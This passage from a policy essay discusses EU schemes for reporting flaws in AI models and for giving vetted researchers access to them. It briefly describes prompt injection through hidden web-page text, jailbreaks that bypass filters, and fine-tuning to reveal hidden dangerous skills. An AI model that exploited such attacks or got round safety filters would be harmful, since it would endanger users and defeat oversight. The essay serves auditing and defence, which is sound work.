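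The scheme could start by accepting reports that a model produces illegal material or breaks a commitment its developer has made, even without a complete definition of a flaw. Signatories of the code of practice already have to tell the AI Office which principles a model should follow, how it should rank them and which topics it should refuse. If they also published these statements, flaggers would have a written standard for each model.

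A developer could weaken the scheme by writing a vague standard, as some platforms did for their auditors, or by narrowing it after a complaint. The "common use" clause proposed by Cattell and colleagues would partly address this. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, such as legal advice, flaws in that use become reportable even if the developer never endorsed it. The AI Office could add a short list of dangers that no developer may exclude, such as help with biological weapons. Disputes about political bias would remain difficult, and a new scheme should leave them out.

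### Publishing dangerous details

A public record of flaws can also help people exploit them. A notice about a counterfeit listing is harmless once the listing has been removed, but a jailbreak may work until the developer retrains the model, and perhaps for longer on another company's model. A central store of unfixed flaws would also attract thieves. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and FLARE-AI reduces it by not keeping the reports.

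Secrecy also has drawbacks, because companies that build on a model need to know its weaknesses, and a developer under no public pressure may delay repairs. A record with two levels would address most of the concern. The public entry would give the type of flaw, the models affected, the date of the report and whether the developer had accepted and repaired the flaw. Only the developers concerned and, for the gravest risks, the AI Office would receive the prompts.

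The code of practice sets a 30-day limit on delaying publication, with an exception. The exception is necessary for the most dangerous findings, but the developer has an interest in using it. Any longer delay should therefore require approval from an independent panel, which should also set an end date.

### Steering towards minor faults

Whoever writes the rules of a reporting programme influences what people look for. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public programme that pays for reports of safety problems as well as security flaws. It covers problems such as *prompt injection*, in which text hidden on a web page, for example, takes control of a user's AI agent. The attack must work at least half the time to qualify. General jailbreaks are out of scope. Flaws outside the listed categories may earn a reward if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

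These limits keep the workload down, and the many jailbreaks found at DEF CON show why OpenAI wants them. But they favour faults that are easy to reproduce and repair. A prompt injection that works 10% of the time would not qualify, even though it would hijack about 100 of every 1,000 agents that visited a page containing it. A tendency that only retraining could correct may not qualify either.

OpenAI does reward research into some serious risks. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the top reward for a jailbreak that defeats its biological safeguards to $50,000, but that programme is private. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues observed that some researchers also chose milder tests because they feared the reaction to more dangerous ones.

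Under an official scheme, the authority that accredits flaggers would also define which flaws have priority, and developers would have to give reasons for rejecting a report. Developers could still choose which flaws to pay rewards for. Regulators should compare the subjects of accepted and rejected reports. Within a year, they could see if a developer was repairing every minor privacy fault but rejecting every report about self-harm.

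### Well-funded flaggers

Testing an AI model thoroughly takes computing power and specialists, so the organisations that could afford accreditation might be security firms that sell protection to developers, or groups whose donors care about one particular risk. A rival developer could also pay for reports about its competitors. Requiring applicants to disclose their funding, as Article 22 applicants must, would expose some of these conflicts of interest, but wealthy organisations could still openly dominate the priority queue.

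It would help to separate flaggers by area of expertise and guarantee each area a share of priority reviews, so that an organisation working on discrimination would not compete for attention with a much richer one working on cyberattacks. *From Reviewers' Lens*, which drew on 9,942 HackerOne reports, also found signs that a reporter's reputation may influence whether reviewers accept a report. Developers could guard against this by using the reporter's status to order the queue, then hiding the reporter's name from the person who judges the evidence.

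Small groups could also share an accredited body. A university laboratory, for example, could receive observations from helplines, teachers and patients' associations, test each one several hundred times and forward those it confirmed, much as hotlines do with reports of illegal content. The laboratory would need public funding, but it could give priority to some of the 20 flaws that accreditation alone would leave at the back of the queue.

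## Vetted access to AI models for independent researchers

A laboratory that tries a prompt 300 times can estimate how often a model fails, but it usually can't tell why the model fails, or whether retraining has removed the cause or only hidden it. To find out, it needs access to parts of the model, or records about it, that only the developer has.

Article 40 of the DSA deals with a similar problem on platforms by letting a public authority obtain internal data for vetted researchers. An equivalent right for AI models would also have to let researchers run a model, measure what happens inside it and sometimes change it.

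### What a researcher could ask for

A general-purpose AI model is built around a huge set of numbers called *weights*, which the developer adjusts during training. When someone enters a prompt, the computer combines it with the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next word, producing intermediate numbers called *activations*. The finished product also has instructions that users don't see and filters that block some prompts and answers.

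| Level of access | A question it could answer | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary use** | Does the chatbot give men and women different career advice? | Little beyond what any customer could do |
| **Use without safety filters** | How much could the model help an attacker if its safeguards failed? | The tester gets the dangerous help |
| **Internal measurements** | Does the model state things that it internally represents as false? | Competitors learn how the model works |
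| **Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples)** | Did safety training remove dangerous knowledge or hide it? | The test creates a more dangerous model |
| **A copy of the weights** | Hardly any that the levels above cannot answer | Theft of the whole model |
| **Training data** | Did a bias come from the data? | Exposure of personal data and trade secrets |
| **Usage logs** | How does the chatbot answer real teenagers who mention suicide? | Exposure of private conversations |
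| **Internal documents** | Did the developer release a model that had failed its own tests? | Leaks of security details |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls ordinary use *black-box* access because the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. *White-box* access lets a tester examine the model's weights and activations and fine-tune it. *Outside-the-box* access covers training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results.

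"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (Casper et al., 2024) argues that tests limited to querying a model and observing its outputs are too weak for a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends on which ones they think of. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

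A black-box tester also cannot separate the model from its filters. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to attack a hospital network, the model may lack the knowledge, it may have learned to refuse, or a filter may have blocked an answer the model had already written. All of these look the same to the tester. But if only the filter blocked the answer, anyone who gets around it will get the instructions.

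Deeper access can also save work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that researchers who see a model's word probabilities can estimate its behaviour directly instead of collecting many answers. Suppose a harmful answer would open with three particular words, and the model gives them probabilities of 5%, 50% and 40%, each based on the words before it. The chance of that opening is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 1%. Without the probabilities, a tester would again need about 300 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing it. The calculation covers only one wording, though, so the researcher still has to work out what other harmful answers might look like.

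*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it carries less risk than deeper access and shows how a system behaves in practice. Those are good reasons to start there, but an ordinary customer account doesn't provide this access reliably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers have updated models during evaluations, set very low query limits, and switched to weaker models at busy times without telling anyone. A researcher may therefore test two models without realizing it. Even the lowest level of access needs a guarantee of a fixed model version and enough queries.

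Hardly any researcher needs a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe *de facto white-box* access, in which researchers run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but cannot download the model. In their comparison of testing methods, this access allows all the white-box techniques. A legal right of access could therefore exclude copies of the weights without preventing much research.

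Researchers define the access labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues put its simpler forms in a middle category, *grey-box*. Brundage and colleagues classify a model's written reasoning as grey-box, but Charnock and colleagues classify it as black-box. The EU's code of practice avoids the labels and promises evaluators "appropriate" access, which is even vaguer. A law should instead list the specific tools researchers can use.

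### The Article 40 procedure applied to a model

Suppose a university team in Lisbon wants to know whether safety training has removed a model's knowledge of how to attack hospital networks. The team plans to fine-tune the model on a few hundred examples and see whether the skill returns. If it returns quickly, the model probably kept the knowledge. A procedure copied from Article 40 would work as follows.

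| Step | Platform data | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| **Inventory** | The platform publishes a data catalogue | The developer lists its models, versions, datasets and internal tests |
| **Application** | The team names the data and the period | The team names the model, the tools and the computing time |
| **Vetting** | The coordinator in the platform's home country decides | The AI Office decides |
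| **Binding request** | The platform must supply the data | The developer must open the model to the team |
| **Objection** | The platform has 15 days to ask for changes | The developer has the same right, with danger to the public as an extra ground |
| **Secure environment** | The team analyses data it cannot take away | The team runs and alters a model it cannot copy |

Charnock and colleagues have in effect drafted an inventory of a developer's unpublished information. They sort it into training data, deployment settings, internal tests and safeguards, and describe what minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure would mean for each. For training data, a developer could name the topics it excluded, estimate how much dangerous material got past its filters, or let researchers query the dataset.

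An inventory is only useful if it is reasonably complete. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* warns that coordinators and researchers have little chance of verifying a platform's objection, partly because the platform's catalogue can be incomplete. AI developers also use models internally that the public doesn't know about. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. Even at the second level, an auditor could spend months working with internal records and still miss an undisclosed training run. Developers should therefore have to give the AI Office a complete inventory, with fines for omissions, and the Office should publish a shorter version.

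The application would have to be less detailed than one under the DSA, which expects researchers to justify each piece of data they request. Rampášek and Mesarčík conclude that the DSA's structure suits research on systemic risks better than adversarial testing, which is valuable partly because it is unpredictable. The Lisbon team can't list every attack in advance, because it will choose each one based on earlier results. Its application should specify the model, the tools and the limits, but not the individual tests.

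The developer should not see the test questions, since it could train the model on them. An AI version of the DSA's public overviews of reasoned requests would have to leave out anything that revealed the questions.

The AI Office is the obvious body to vet applicants, because it already supervises these models and a central office would avoid the DSA's dependence on the Irish coordinator. But it is part of the Commission, whereas Digital Services Coordinators must be independent of government. It would also need staff who can assess researchers' plans for attacking a model as well as their plans for protecting data.

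The Commission has already worked out much of the detail of the binding request for its own use. According to the law firm CMS, a draft regulation on how the Commission would evaluate models under the AI Act lets it require access through programming interfaces, source code, weights and the computers that host the model. The draft also covers the appointment of independent experts. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, welcomed the draft in April for giving companies and evaluators legal certainty. Lawmakers could reuse these technical terms for vetted researchers, but exclude access to the weights.

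A developer would probably use its right to object by proposing a substitute. It might offer the Lisbon team the fine-tuning service it sells to businesses, which could screen out training examples about cyberattacks. The skill would then fail to return, and the team would wrongly conclude that the model had lost it. Here too, the researchers should have a right to comment on the substitute.

The secure environment is the least finished part. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) argues that the technology is mature enough that developers can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse access. Brundage and colleagues describe a promising trial that OpenMined, which makes such tools, ran with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. It used *secure enclaves*, sealed areas of a processor that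 hide the model from the tester and the tests from the developer. But when they wrote, such trials had covered only small systems that no customer used. Charnock and colleagues add that the tools still need to handle large computations more efficiently.

The technology was therefore not ready for the largest models in early 2026. Until it is, the Lisbon team could work on the developer's premises or through a special interface, with an outside body keeping the logs. This protects the model well but the tests less well.

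### Dangerous skills

Regulators who vet researchers under the DSA have no reason to consider whether applicants might use a platform's records to attack a hospital. The risk of such misuse matters a great deal when researchers seek access to an unfiltered AI model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to help with a cyberattack. If the Lisbon experiment succeeds, the team will have produced a model that gives attack instructions.

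Background checks, supervised sessions and the deletion of the altered model at the end would reduce this risk. The duty to publish also needs an exception. The team could report whether the skill returned and roughly how much training it took, but withhold the training examples. For biological weapons, even the list of test questions can be hazardous, so it would be better to leave that work to public institutes with security clearance.

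Access to internal measurements carries a more commercial risk. Charnock and colleagues note that researchers have shown a model's probabilities can reveal details of its size and design. An environment that limits the number of queries and checks the data leaving it would make those details harder to extract.

### Private conversations

Some of the most useful research would need usage logs, because invented prompts cannot show what people ask or how a conversation develops over weeks. But people tell chatbots about illnesses, crimes and marriages, often in enough detail to identify them even without their names.

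A common proposal is to let researchers run a program on the logs and take away only totals. This works for frequent events but poorly for rare ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations mention suicide, and a program catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 900 real cases and 9,990 false ones. Only 8% of the flagged conversations will be about suicide, so any total based on them would be nearly worthless. To correct the program, a few trained people need to read a sample of real conversations in a closed environment.

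A legal right of access would help developers comply with privacy law when they share conversations with researchers. According to the European Commission's delegated act on Article 40 of the DSA, the article creates a "legal obligation" under the GDPR for platforms to process the personal data that vetted researchers need. A developer that shares conversations voluntarily can't rely on that obligation and needs another legal basis. The AI Act could create a similar obligation for developers, with strict limits on which conversations researchers may see.

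### Computing costs

Handing over a dataset takes a platform some engineering time, but every test of a model uses computing power. The expense is manageable for ordinary queries. If an answer cost one cent, a team could try 1,000 prompts 300 times each for $3,000. Fine-tuning a very large model is harder to support, because it takes expensive processors away from other work and may need supervision from the developer's engineers.

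The DSA requires a secure environment to have enough computing power for the research project. Applying this rule to AI models without a limit would invite enormous requests. It would be more realistic to give each approved project a free allowance large enough for most black-box studies, and research funders could pay for anything beyond it.

### Models that change before the vetting ends

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, Opus 4.1 on 5 August and Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September. Developers have not slowed their releases since. The table compares the intervals between these releases with the time limits for researchers, ignoring public holidays.

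| Period | Calendar days |
|---|---|
| One week of testing, as outside evaluators got for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 | 7 |
| 20 business days of testing, the code of practice's norm for most evaluations | 28 |
| From Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 | 75 |
| 80 working days for a coordinator to decide on an application | 112 |
| From Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | 130 |
| A disputed application in which everyone uses the full time | 232 |

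A team that applied to study Opus 4 on the day of its release could have waited until 11 September for a decision, five weeks after the model's successor came out. A dispute would have delayed access until January 2026. These dates are based on the legal deadlines, and a coordinator may extend its own deadline.

Studies of training data or of last year's conversations can still be useful after a delay, and so can studies of an older model that some companies still use in their products. But a warning about a model's dangerous capabilities is much less useful once a newer model has replaced it.

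Lawmakers could separate vetting people from approving projects. The AI Office would check a team's independence and security once, with approval lasting perhaps two years, and then decide on each project within 20 working days. Private bug bounty programmes, which pay selected outsiders to look for flaws, already work somewhat like this. According to Rampášek and Mesarčík, these programmes admit researchers with a verified record of skill and trustworthiness, sometimes after a background check.

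Developers should also have to keep each major version available to approved projects for a few years after withdrawing it. Charnock and colleagues consider stable access to a superseded model important for repeating earlier tests. Storing the weights is cheap, and the developer would only need to run them when an approved project asked.

### Who would pass the DSA's tests

An authority that carefully applied the DSA's conditions on affiliation, independence and funding to the organisations that examine AI models today would probably reach the following results.

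| Evaluator | Ties to the developer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No payment, but free use of models and some social ties | Pass, with disclosure |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No payment | Pass |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Relies on OpenAI for access | Depends on any payment |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers | Probably fail |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic pays for the work | Fail |
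| A university laboratory with free credits from a developer | Saves money on queries | Pass if the credits are small and disclosed |

The DSA's funding rules would cover a paid consultant but not an evaluator who relies on a company for access to its models. In their survey of the field, Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators "depend on company goodwill", because they could lose access to the next model if they publish a critical report. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so people who face this pressure helped write the description. METR has since published criticism of Anthropic, which shows that an evaluator can resist the pressure, though this is easier for a well-funded organisation with a strong reputation than for a new one.

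Unlike a disclosure form, a legal right of access would solve this problem. An evaluator that could regain access through the AI Office would have less to lose by publishing unfavorable findings.

Shareholdings need a separate rule because many specialists have worked at AI companies and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar an audit's leader from holding shares in the audited company but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. That is a sensible compromise in such a small field, since they estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety assessment of the most capable models. For vetted research, the ban should also cover shares in a direct competitor.

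The affiliation test is the hardest to justify. It would exclude independent security researchers, who find many of the flaws in ordinary software. A good research plan should be enough for normal use of a fixed model version, as it is for publicly accessible data under the DSA. Researchers who want access to unfiltered models, fine-tuning or logs need an institution that can take responsibility for security. An individual or a small charity could join one for a single project.

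### Ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one lasting several months would cost $1 million or more. Many research projects would be narrower and cheaper. Even at those prices, 20 projects a year at $450,000 each and five at $1 million each would cost $14 million, about a fifth of the funding commitments METR raised over six months.

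A levy on developers could cover that. It should be based on turnover in the EU or the computing power used in training, because loss-making companies don't pay the DSA's supervisory fee, which is based on net income. The AI Office could collect the money and an independent research council could award it.

Pierri and colleagues identified a problem with relying on grants alone in platform research. Funders often want proof that a team will get the data, but a team without funding can't afford the long application for it, so newcomers get neither. Computing costs make this worse for AI research. Approval by the AI Office could come with a fixed grant and computing allowance, so that teams would get access and funding together.

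Public institutes could supply the equipment. A university team would use an institute's secure rooms and processors instead of building its own, and the developer would have to trust a few sites instead of dozens. Brundage and colleagues also discuss funding from insurers, who want accurate information about the risks they cover. Such funding may suit audits, but an insurer has little reason to pay for a study of how chatbots treat small political parties.

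### Proposals for a legal right

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* comes close to proposing an equivalent of Article 40 for AI models. It calls for legislation as a "backstop" for important projects that developers would rather decline. It gives the example of a US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, under which the National Science Foundation would vet projects and social media companies would have to supply internal information for them.

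Pierri and colleagues propose extending the DSA instead. They argue that language models such as ChatGPT already meet its criteria, because they are intermediary services with millions of EU users and can create systemic risks, for example in elections. The Commission has since adopted part of this argument in designating ChatGPT, and researchers will be able to seek data from OpenAI under Article 40 from January 2027.

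It is uncertain how much access researchers will get. Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA* suggested that requests could extend to model data or training processes. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) describe ChatGPT as a hybrid because it can answer with or without searching the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess even if the designation does not cover it directly. Researchers studying those risks could then request data about it.

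Article 40 gives access only to data, which limits its use for AI research. Conversation logs, internal test results and records of changes to a filter count as data, but access to an unfiltered model or permission to fine-tune it does not in any ordinary sense. The Lisbon team would therefore probably fail to get the access it needs under the DSA, however generously a coordinator interpreted the designation.

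In the same article, Vermeulen and Lemoine say that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. This is hard to reconcile with Katrin Weller's account later that month that coordinators had approved no applications, so Vermeulen and Lemoine may mean that AlgorithmWatch had applied for access. The project is still a good example of research on AI that needs a company's records and poses no danger to anyone.

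A modest change to the AI Act could cover the rest. The scientific panel can already ask the Commission to demand information from a developer for the panel's own work. Lawmakers could let vetted researchers ask the AI Office to use its powers of access for an approved project, and require the office to answer within a fixed time. This would need fewer new rules than a separate system, but the AI Office would need many more staff.

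### Public institutes and private agreements as alternatives

Some of this work arguably belongs to the state. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR had at most about 50 employees and Apollo Research about 20. A public institute can handle secret information, and the government can act on its findings. Giving unfiltered models to universities as well would increase the number of people who might leak or misuse them.

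That argument is persuasive for weapons and serious cyberattacks, but less so for discrimination, mental health or the news, because governments tend to test for risks that match their priorities and security expertise. They also publish little about their tests, though the UK institute is a partial exception. Governments also have interests of their own when they want to attract AI companies or buy their products.

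Private agreements are a stronger alternative, because METR's work inside Anthropic produced a public report within three months. Negotiated access can also reveal more than access defined by a list of rights. Anthropic's employees may talk openly to a METR researcher working alongside them, and would probably be more careful with an outsider making a binding request.

But these agreements help only the organisations that a developer chooses. The Lisbon team does not benefit from METR's desk in San Francisco, and neither does a group that wants to study a subject the developer would rather avoid. A right of access could work as a fallback. Researchers would ask the developer first, and turn to the AI Office if it refused or had not replied within 20 working days. This would give developers a reason to offer reasonable terms early, and the AI Office would handle only the disputes.
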